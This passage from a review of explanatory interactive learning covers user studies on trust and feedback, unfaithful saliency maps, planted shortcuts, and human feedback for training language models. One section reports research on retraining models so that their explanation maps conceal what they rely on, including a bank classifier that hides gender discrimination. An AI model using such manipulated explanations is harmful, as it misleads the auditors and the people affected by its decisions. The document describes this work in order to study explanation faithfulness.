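Both kinds of feedback improved the weak model, and words did slightly better than labels. The comparison somewhat favors words, because each person who named words supplied about 60 of them and also indicated the right sport. But seeing an explanation made almost no difference. For both models and both kinds of feedback, accuracy differed by less than about 0.2 percentage points depending on whether people had seen the highlighted words.

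The highlighting did influence which words people chose. With the weak model, 28% of the words named by people who saw explanations were already among the model's top-ranked words, compared with 21% for people who didn't see them. With the strong model, the figures were 52% and 40%. People may have agreed with the highlighted words or copied them. Either way, they spent part of their effort repeating information the model already had, when explanations are supposed to help people supply what it lacks.

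Two sets of experiments therefore found no gain in model accuracy from showing people the model's reasons when the means of feedback stayed the same. But this result applies to easy material. Almost anyone can name words about hockey without help, and neither set of experiments included a planted shortcut that people could have discovered only through an explanation. Corrections helped most in tests where the whole problem was a shortcut, such as those with grey squares on pictures.

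The effects on people's attitudes were larger. With the weak model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. People reacted worst when they saw an explanation but couldn't give feedback, and best when they could give feedback but saw no explanation.

Smith-Renner and colleagues expected explanations to be especially frustrating when people couldn't fix the faults they saw. The data don't support this expectation very well. Feedback reduced frustration by about the same amount whether or not people saw explanations, and in their written answers people mainly complained that the model was poor. The highlighting may have made the model look worse than necessary, because it sometimes marked words that pointed to the other sport.

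With the strong model, neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect on frustration. But people who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who did neither. The researchers suggest that users may not want to give detailed feedback unless they understand why the model needs it. They recommend offering explanations and feedback together, at least for simple models like these. In both experiments, nearly everyone said being able to give feedback was important.

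### Does correcting a model make people trust it less?

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about feedback. They showed 153 people the results of a simulated face detector on 90 photographs. The researchers had placed the boxes marking detected faces by hand and made 18 of the 90 results wrong.

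One group deleted misplaced boxes and drew missing ones, believing the detector would learn from these corrections after each round of 30 photographs. To make this believable, the program paused for 45 seconds between rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong and believed their answers would go to the researchers. People who corrected the boxes trusted the detector less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

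The researchers had expected people to trust a system more if it improved after their feedback. They suggest that people remember errors better when they correct them, because correcting an error takes longer than noting it. But the groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed would happen to their answers, so the experiment could not show which difference mattered.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the effect of correcting the detector's boxes from the effect of believing that it was learning. The study combined two groups from the original experiment with two new ones, 107 people in total, and kept the detector's accuracy at 80%. Believing that the detector was learning had no significant effect. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think that it had got worse. Their estimates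 of its accuracy were lower, but just short of significance, and their trust did not differ significantly from other participants'. The abstract still reports lower trust as a finding. The evidence that giving feedback lowers trust is weaker than the title of the 2020 paper suggests, although the newer experiment had fewer people in each group and could have missed a modest effect.

The face detector did not explain its decisions, so the researchers then ran two experiments with a classifier that did. It labeled textbook passages as history or computer science and showed the five words that most influenced each label. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the labels and rated the words, and some also replaced the words with better ones. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment, one with 144 online workers and the other with 94 computing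 students.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the kind of feedback explains the difference. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting a box feels like fixing a machine's mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history text, so choosing them feels more like teaching the system their own judgment. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary this directly, and that the text classifier, unlike the face detector, also gave explanations.

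The hockey and baseball experiment is also hard to reconcile with their account. Whether a message is about hockey is usually as clear-cut as whether a photograph contains a face, yet people who corrected labels in that experiment trusted the weak model more than people who gave no feedback. Effort may matter more than subjectivity, since clicking on a label is easier than redrawing a box. No experiment has yet varied effort and subjectivity separately in the same task.

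The textbook experiments could also have tested whether people notice when a model's reasons are bad. The researchers had altered the classifier to treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history. However, they analysed people's impressions of the system, not whether people removed those words, and they never retrained the classifier.

### When the errors come early

The order in which people see a model's mistakes while teaching it may have a lasting effect on how they judge it. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) found that people who saw a system's weaknesses early relied more on themselves and made significantly fewer errors, but underestimated what the system could do. People who first saw it do well relied on it too much. If the same happened during teaching, a run of correct answers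 at the start could make people careless about later mistakes, and the quality of their corrections would depend on the order in which examples happened to appear.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, doubted that the earlier studies had settled this. People in the 2021 study chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. In explanatory interactive learning, the system usually chooses the items and people correct it. The 2020 face study did let people correct the system, but it compared accuracy only between rounds and relied on self-reported trust, which often predicts behaviour poorly. The system's errors were also so obvious that the order in which people saw them might have made little difference.

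Pesenti and colleagues therefore ran two larger experiments with 713 people in total. They too used a fictitious face detector, but blurred the photographs so that some faces were hard to find. Each photograph contained one face and one box, which the researchers presented as the explanation for the detector's answer. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers could then measure how much of the true face area each person's final box covered, and how much it overlapped with the detector's box.

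In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 photographs in one session. The detector put 60% of its boxes in the right place for every group, but its errors came mostly in the first half for one group, mostly in the second half for another and evenly throughout for a third. In the other experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the detector had learned from users' feedback in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was identical for everyone, so any difference between the groups in that session had to come from what they had seen in the first.

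| | Errors mostly early | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One session** | | | |
| Overlap with the true face | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Overlap with the detector's wrong boxes, hard photographs | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rating of the detector's accuracy and reliability (1–7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| **Second of two sessions** | *After 40% correct* | *After 60% correct* | *After 80% correct* |
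| Overlap with the true face | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Overlap with the detector's boxes, all photographs | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Rating of the detector's accuracy and reliability (1–7) | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

The order of the errors hardly mattered. The clearest effect was that people who saw most of the errors early in a session stayed further from the detector's wrong boxes when the photograph was hard. The 2021 study found an effect in the same direction, but this one was small and did not show up in people's ratings. How well people corrected wrong boxes also differed slightly, but the differences varied between the two experiments, and the researchers think they may be noise. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle to explanatory interactive learning. One of the researchers, Stefano Teso, helped invent CAIPI, but the result does not depend on a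 generous reading of the numbers.

It does depend on a very simple kind of explanation. Honeycutt and colleagues say of their own detector that a box around a face is closer to an answer than to a reason. Anyone can see whether such a box is correct. A saliency map on a chest scan is much harder to judge, and a person who is unsure may rely more on earlier impressions. Pesenti and colleagues themselves call for tests with other tasks and with explanations based on concepts or examples.

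The study also did not measure anchoring on the box itself, because no group had to find the faces without a box. People covered less of the face when the detector had put the box in the wrong place (0.69) than in the right place (0.80). A wrong box might have misled them, but anyone who simply confirmed a correct box got a perfect score. The order of items in real active learning is not random either. Ghai and colleagues found that the questions get harder as the model improves, so the teacher's own mistakes and the model's may become more common together.

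### Is lower trust a cost?

It is more useful to ask whether people's trust rises and falls with the quality of the model, and whether their estimates of its accuracy are close to the truth, than whether their trust is high or low. A low score on a trust questionnaire isn't good or bad by itself, because nobody can say whether 3 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in a detector that places 60% of its boxes correctly.

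Explanations seemed to help people judge how much to trust a model. In the income task, people who saw explanations rated their trust in the barely trained model at 2.42 out of 5 and in the well-trained one at 2.99, while people who saw only predictions trusted the worse model more. Smith-Renner and colleagues' explanations lowered trust in the weak model but had no clear overall effect on trust in the strong one. In these cases, lower trust looks like good calibration. Hiding explanations for the first few rounds, as Teso and Kersting advise, would protect people from arbitrary reasons but also remove a sign that the model is not ready to use.

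The drop in trust among people who corrected face boxes is harder to justify. Both groups saw the same 18 errors, but the people who corrected them gave lower estimates of the detector's accuracy, even when it was improving. Honeycutt and colleagues later described this as underestimating the system. They worry that people who distrust a good system will stop using it. Their 2020 paper mentions train operators who disabled alarms they distrusted, after which accidents increased.

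Misjudging a model has different consequences for someone who is still teaching it. The office worker may spend an extra evening correcting her filter if she underrates it, or stop too soon and miss messages if she overrates it. People in several of the studies overrated the model. In both textbook experiments, people in every group thought the classifier had become more accurate over three rounds, although it had not changed. Of the people who had given the weak hockey and baseball model no feedback, 53% expected it to get a message right that it had previously got wrong. Some thought such programs improve just by running.

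The feedback groups' higher trust in that weak model is ambiguous for the same reason. They rated the model before it had improved, so their trust was too high if they were judging its current state. It was partly justified if they were judging what the model would become with their feedback, since retraining later raised its accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points.

How people act on each explanation tests calibration more directly than how they rate the whole system. In Pesenti and colleagues' first experiment, people's final boxes overlapped with the detector's by 0.80 when it was right and by only 0.18 when it was wrong. They rated the detector low, at about 3 out of 7, but still accepted most of its good boxes and moved most of its bad ones.

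## Does a correction change the model's reasoning or only its explanation?

When the office worker drags a bar in EluciDebug, she changes the filter itself, but a saliency map or a list of LIME scores only approximates what a model relied on. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model in fact relied on. If an explanation is unfaithful, even a sensible correction can go wrong. Suppose the worker wants her filter to recognise messages about the budget by their content and not by Bob's name:

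| Failure | What the explanation shows | What the filter relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Bob's name | The words about the budget | She corrects a fault that isn't there |
| Missed fault | The words about the budget | Bob's name | She sees nothing to correct |
| Cosmetic correction | Bob's name at first, then the budget | Bob's name throughout | She wrongly believes that she has fixed the filter |

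Teso and colleagues warn that asking people to correct a false alarm deceives them and teaches the model nothing. Partly wrong explanations may also do little to help people understand a model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people practised predicting an AI system's decisions over 20 rounds. Those who saw fully correct explanations were reliably better than chance by the seventh round, but the groups whose explanations were 85%, 70% or 55% correct never were during the practice.

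### Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds

To find out whether explanations reveal shortcuts, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made such models for *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, which came from a bone-age task, the shortcut was a hospital tag on the images of children who had not reached puberty. For other models, the shortcut was stripes or a blurred background.

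The researchers checked each model by adding the tag to images that didn't have it. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the tagged class, they counted the model as faulty. If fewer than 10% switched for any of the planted signals, they counted it as sound. They then compared saliency maps on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

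| Maps compared | Three gradient-based methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model against sound model, on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the image contained it and the model relied on it. They also highlighted it, though somewhat less strongly, when the model ignored it, so they gave false alarms. On untagged images, Guided Backprop produced nearly the same maps for both models. The other methods' maps differed more, but someone inspecting a single model has no version that ignores the tag to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

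No method reliably revealed the blurred background. Real shortcuts can be just as hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

They also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers named them, and it gave few false alarms. But when they named only ordinary medical concepts, its scores for faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable.

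Finally, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The median ratings for the faulty classifier were:

| What people saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
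| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning. That is slightly too harsh, since every type of explanation lowered the median by a point. But the median fell only to 3, the middle of the scale, and only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly turned against the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which builds on this work, however, suggests in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown shortcuts.

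These results are consistent with the wolf experiment, in which nearly all the students noticed the snow. Snow is easy to see, and it appeared in the pictures the students saw. Explanations seem to help people more with confirming a visible shortcut they already suspect than with discovering one that nobody has thought of.

### Changing the map and keeping the model

Correction methods penalize a model for wrong reasons. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) used the same kind of penalty to deceive people. They further trained three networks that classified photographs into 1,000 categories, adding a penalty on the networks' saliency maps. One version of the penalty lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest in the original map, much as if a person had marked them all as wrong reasons.

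With Grad-CAM maps, this version met the researchers' own criterion for success on 96% to nearly 100% of 10,000 test photographs. The networks' accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

Heo and colleagues tested whether one of these networks had changed its reasons along with its map. They disturbed parts of each photograph in order of importance and measured how much the prediction worsened. When they used the original map's order, the retrained network's predictions worsened almost exactly as much as the original network's. When they used the new map's order, the predictions worsened less than when they disturbed parts at random. The network therefore still seemed to rely on the same parts of the picture, which the new map hid.

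Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why this is possible with a bank that discriminates against women. Its classifier multiplies gender (+1 for men, −1 for women) by 0.9 and income by 0.1, and adds the results. The bank then adds the applicant's tax as a third feature. Tax is always 40% of income, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing a single decision. For a woman whose income is 1 on the bank's scale, the two classifiers work out as follows:

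| | Gender | Income | Tax | Total score | Probability of a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | −0.9 | +0.1 | – | −0.8 | 31% |
| Altered classifier | −0.9 | +400.1 | −400 | −0.8 | 31% |

A man with the same income has a 73% chance under either classifier. But an explanation of the altered classifier shows two financial reasons so large that gender looks negligible beside them.

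Images leave far more room for this. The pixels of real photographs vary together, so real images cover only a small part of all possible pixel combinations. Training determines how a network responds to the changes that occur in real images, but not how it responds to other changes. Many explanation methods measure both responses. Anders and colleagues prove that if data with D features vary in only d directions, then for any explanation one chooses, another classifier gives identical outputs on all the data and has an explanation close to the chosen one. The mean squared distance between the two explanations, on a suitable scale, is at most d/D. If pictures of 784 pixels varied in 20 directions, for instance, the limit would be about 0.026.

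In their experiments, they trained image classifiers whose explanation maps resembled the number 42 whatever the picture showed, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. As a defence, they propose discarding the part of an explanation that concerns changes never found in the data. This made the maps much harder to manipulate, but the preparation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for small colour photographs.

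Both groups set out to produce misleading maps, whereas someone correcting a wolf classifier does not. Their experiments show that a correction can change a model's explanation without changing its reasoning, but not that this is common. Still, training reduces a penalty by whatever route is easiest, and it may be easier to hide the model's reason for a prediction than to replace it with a better one.

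### Reversing the shortcut

Researchers can check whether a correction changed the model without looking at any explanation. They test the model on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the answer, or predicts the wrong one. For the wolf classifier, they could add snow to pictures at random, or collect pictures of wolves on grass and huskies in snow. A model that relied only on snow would do no better than guessing on the random pictures and would get nearly all the reversed ones wrong. The office worker can do a small version of this test by changing the sender's name on a few messages and checking whether the filter moves them.

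*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) reversed the shortcut between training and testing in two medical tasks. In one, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection and 90% of those without it came from the other. The test data reversed this. In the other task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front.

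The researchers compared ordinary training with several methods that use a mask, an outline of the relevant region:

- Training on images with the pixels outside the mask scrambled.
- ActDiff, which trains the network to respond to the full image as it would to the scrambled one.
- The input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- GradMask, a variant of that penalty.

They measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also measured how much the saliency map overlapped with the mask, on a scale from 0 to 1.

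| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: map overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

A better map did not always come with better predictions. GradMask and ActDiff improved both on the heart images. But on pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its map got slightly worse. GradMask produced the best pneumonia map, but its predictions were no better than guessing. That was still an improvement on an AUC of 0.20, which suggests that the network had stopped relying on the direction of the beam without learning to recognise the disease.

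Saliency maps gave a clear false alarm in an artificial task where networks had to tell pictures of one cross from pictures of two. The position of a small box in one of the corners also revealed the answer. One network was trained on pictures in which everything but the crosses was scrambled, so it couldn't learn to use the box, and it still performed well when the researchers reversed the box's position. Its saliency maps highlighted the box anyway.

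Viviano and colleagues now doubt that saliency maps can show whether a model has learned a shortcut. Their evidence is weaker for the heart images, because the mask was only a circle that cut off the edges. Differences between the two collections may well have remained inside the circle, and a network could use them and still produce a good saliency map. The data sets were also small and the reversals were extreme. The methods could also hurt performance. When the pneumonia data contained no shortcut, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76, while ActDiff reached 0.60.

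### Is it the car, its type or its colour?

A faithful explanation can still be too vague to correct. Suppose a saliency map highlights a red sports car, and the model is using the colour as a shortcut. A person who marks the car as irrelevant tells the model to ignore the whole car, not just its colour, while a person who approves the map leaves the shortcut in place.

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a network trained on pictures of handwritten digits whose colour gave away the answer. The network classified every training picture correctly but only 23% of test pictures, in which the colours no longer matched the digits. When it called a zero a nine, the map explaining its prediction highlighted the zero. The network was relying on the digit's colour instead of its shape, but the map showed only location, so a user would have found no wrong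 region to cross out.

Their solution is a concept-based model with two parts. The first turns a picture into a table that lists each object's shape, size, material and colour. The second uses the table to decide the picture's class, and the explanation gives each table entry a score. A person can then reject the model's use of "grey" while accepting its use of "cube".

They tested it on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes:

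| Class | Rule | Shortcut in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test scenes, the large cube could have any colour and the small sphere could be rubber. A program simulated the user, giving an ordinary image network the outlines of the relevant objects and giving the concept-based model the true rules. The researchers repeated the experiment on CLEVR-Hans7, which has seven classes.

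| Accuracy without the shortcut | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, uncorrected | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Image network, corrected through its map | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Concept-based model, uncorrected | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Concept-based model, corrected through concepts | 91.3% | 95.0% |

On CLEVR-Hans3, correcting the visual map made the network highlight the right objects but hardly changed its accuracy, while correcting the concepts raised accuracy by almost ten points. Stammer and colleagues say that visual correction "fails" on the CLEVR-Hans data. That is true of CLEVR-Hans3, but on the larger CLEVR-Hans7, visual correction raised accuracy slightly more than concept correction did.

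Applying a single rule to all pictures, that grey should never count, raised accuracy on class 1 from 53% to 84%. But average accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, a gain well within the variation between runs.

The comparison favours the concept-based model because its first part, which reads the objects, had already learned from scenes with every shape, size, material and colour labelled. The image network never received those labels. Stammer and colleagues assumed the first part was nearly perfect. When they gave the second part a table with no errors, the corrected model made almost no mistakes.

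Outside such artificial scenes, a model's learned concept can be impure, meaning that its score also carries information about something else. Suppose the detector for "cube" gives 0.95 for grey cubes and 0.85 for cubes of other colours. A model barred from using colour could still use that difference to pick out grey cubes, so the shortcut would remain even though the explanation listed only "cube".

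Teso and colleagues note that imperfect concepts are hard to spot and can spoil both a model's predictions and the meaning of its explanations. Isaac Lage and Finale Doshi-Velez built a system that helps experts correct such concepts by having them answer questions, such as whether a prescription for the sedative lorazepam should count toward the concept "depression". This takes more of the expert's time, and it helps only if the questions are about the right inputs.

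### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) tested whether networks had learned the reason they were taught, using new pictures that shared only that reason with the training pictures. Some networks learned to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones, and then had to classify triangles and circles alone. Others learned to tell whether a triangle pointed upwards, and then had to judge slices cut from the middle of triangles. Each accuracy figure is an average over 30 networks, and guessing would give 50%.

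| Test | Training pictures | Labels only | Input-gradient penalty | Tao and Shokri's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle or circle | 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| Triangle or circle | 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| Triangle or circle | 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| Slices of triangles | 50 | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| Slices of triangles | 100 | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

The penalty made little difference on the heads and did harm on the slices. Tao and Shokri say this is because saliency maps are an unreliable guide to what a network uses, and because the two parts of the loss can pull its weights in opposite directions. Their own method alternates between training the network on the labels and training an added layer to make the full picture's internal features resemble those of a copy with everything outside the explanation blanked out. Its advantage disappeared in one case,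 where 90% of 1,000 pictures of foxes and cats belonged to one class. They also point out that when people already know the shortcut, removing it from the data is simpler and works better than penalising it.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, made the most direct comparison between changing explanations and changing data. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. Some networks were trained with penalties that kept the saliency map on the clothing. Others were trained on the original pictures plus copies that showed only the clothing, a method related to CAIPI's corrected copies. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures where the shortcut was random.

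| Use of the clothing outlines | Largest average gain in accuracy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the explanation | 1.6 points | Maps agreed with the outlines by up to 14 points more |
| Changes to the training pictures | 4.8 points | Networks relied more on the clothing |

The penalties therefore improved the maps much more than the models. These averages include networks that had barely learned the shortcut and so had little room to improve, and the clearest improvements came where the shortcut was strongest. But Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by the network's accuracy on the shortcut-free test pictures, so the comparison, if anything, favored the penalties.

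These results are less favourable to penalties than the earlier tests with grey squares, in which penalties restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The pictures may explain the difference, since a square on a plain background is easy to separate from a digit. Copies showing only the clothing worked best for the corner squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the answer. They helped less with the colour cast, because cutting out a shirt removes its background but leaves the shirt tinted.

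## What changes when the model is a large language model?

Suppose the office worker now wants a chatbot to answer her mail as well as sort it. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which writes text one word or word fragment at a time. Unlike EluciDebug, it has no short list of words that she could edit, but she can tell it in ordinary English what is wrong with a draft. The usual way of training these models on human feedback doesn't use such comments.

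### Choosing the better of two answers

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its standard form, it works as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

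The reward model learns scores that fit the formula

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

For example, if A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices. Either way, developers collect choices because they can't write down a precise definition of a good answer. Manning's textbook chapter *Preference Data* calls the choices a "proxy signal" for what people want.

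Suppose the chatbot drafts two replies to the colleague who asked about Saturday's game. One is short and friendly, and the other is long, formal and wrong about the starting time. The worker picks the first, and the system records only her choice, without asking for her reason. From that choice, the reward model could learn that people like accurate replies, short ones or friendly ones. The worker, in turn, never learns why the chatbot wrote either draft. The method that developers use to fit chatbots to human wishes thus repeats the old division between explanation and correction.

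*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice of this kind as "a single bit of information". Dix and colleagues pointed out that the same screen could also include a question about why people chose as they did. Even a brief reason narrows the possible explanations for a choice. In an example from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, someone says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape, which suggests that its weight doesn't matter to them.

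### Marking the passages that need work

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for reasons as well as choices. The annotators read pairs of long answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked boxes to say why. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one and was trained to prefer each version to the one before.

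Annotators took 455 seconds per pair to do all this, compared with 419 seconds when they only chose the better answer. Giving reasons added only 9% to the time because they had to read both answers closely in either case.

Four people then compared answers from the resulting models. The table shows their judgements as Elo scores, a rating system from chess.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo score |
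|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 |
| People's choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and the same answer with one passage rewritten | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and the fully rewritten one | 277 | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1,303 | 1634 |

By the usual Elo formula, the best model would win about 73% of comparisons with the model trained on choices. The evidence is thin, with only 263 judgements on 40 prompts and a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 247 Elo points for the gap between the two models.

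The experiment also had no group in which the model rewrote its answers without human marks, so some of the gain may come from rewriting alone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes such a comparison. An AI judge preferred answers revised with users' feedback to a single-stage baseline, but it preferred revisions made without the feedback to revisions made with it. Another test in the same paper found a consistent gain from feedback. When the original answers contained deliberate faults, feedback also shifted the revisions from style toward facts, completeness and logic. A judge that gives most weight to style could miss that benefit.

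People can also be poor judges of which critiques will help. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), human evaluators preferred one model's critiques to those from two others, but the revisions based on all three were about equally good.

### Making a critique last

The chatbot can fix the draft if the office worker tells it that the starting time is wrong. The correction alone doesn't change the model, which may make the same mistake in another conversation. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on two-turn conversations did little to fix this. The model got better at using a critique, but its first attempts were hardly better than those of a model trained without critiques.

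Researchers have tried two remedies. In self-distillation, the model answers a question, receives a critique and answers again. Training then makes the model more likely to give the second answer when it sees only the original question. In feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict the critique.

Self-distillation depends on what the revised answers are compared with. Reinforcement learning usually rewards an answer for scoring above the average of its group. If a critique is so helpful that all eight revised answers are correct, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues therefore compare revised answers with the average first attempt. If a quarter of the first attempts were correct, each correct revision scores 0.75 above that average.

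On puzzles in which the solver has to work out who is lying, the model's first answers were correct 37% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning, 80% after self-distillation and 88% after feedback modelling. The gains were much smaller on a standard set of mathematics problems, where the corresponding figures were 53%, 55% and 57%. When the researchers replaced the critiques with a bare statement of whether the answer was correct, self-distillation worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered.

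A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, rather than a person, wrote these critiques. The learner had only eight billion, so it may have benefited from the stronger model's knowledge as well as from the richer form of feedback. A tired annotator would probably write shorter and less reliable critiques.

### Right choices for bad reasons

Some reward models now write critiques too. These generative reward models compare two answers in words before naming the better one, so people can read their stated reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, checked how often such models chose the right answer but gave a flawed critique. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model built for the task.

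In one of their examples, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model rates both as factually correct and ranks the first higher for its structure. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. With only two choices, a model will often be right by luck or for a bad reason, much as the wolf classifier was right about wolves in the snow. On mathematics problems, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right answer, this mismatch in reasons was very rare.

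These percentages depend on an automatic comparison with a human critique, and the researchers validated that comparison on just 49 examples. A critique that differs from one person's may also be sound, because two people can have different good reasons. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on which passages to mark.

Wang and colleagues used the human critiques to train a reward model. It received no points for a wrong choice, one point for a right choice, and a bonus if its main arguments also matched the human critic's. This improved its choices, but few data sets contain written critiques. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore extended 12,000 human critiques to another 48,000 comparisons for which people had recorded only a choice.

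Their system trains a helper model on the human critiques to write a checklist of points that a good critique of two given answers should cover. The helper then marks each point as matched (m), missing (u) or incorrect (e) in the reward model's critique, which receives the score

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. An error lowers the score more than an omission does. As in Wang and colleagues' method, the score counts only when the choice itself is right.

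| | Trained on choices only | Trained with checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Average over seven tests, Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Average over seven tests, Gemma3-12B | 67.4 | 70.3 |

The benefit carried over to a language model trained with the Gemma-based reward model. On an instruction-following test, the language model scored 84.8 before this training, 83.7 after training with the choices-only reward model, and 87.1 after training with the new one.

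In both projects, people critiqued the two answers without seeing the reward model's critique, and a program then compared their critiques with the model's. Like the annotators of film reviews, the human critics gave reasons without knowing which of the model's reasons needed correcting.

### What a preference data set rewards

Developers can also look for the reasons hidden in choices that people have already made. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a method with three steps:

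1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The method subtracts one list from the other, and a sparse autoencoder learns to express the difference through a few recurring features. It learns 32 features per data set and uses about four for each pair of answers.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in plain words. Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs.
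3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same.

They applied the method to seven data sets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Here are some of the features they found:

| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31% |
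| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH-RLHF, a data set for training helpful and harmless assistants | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| Community Alignment, a data set about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
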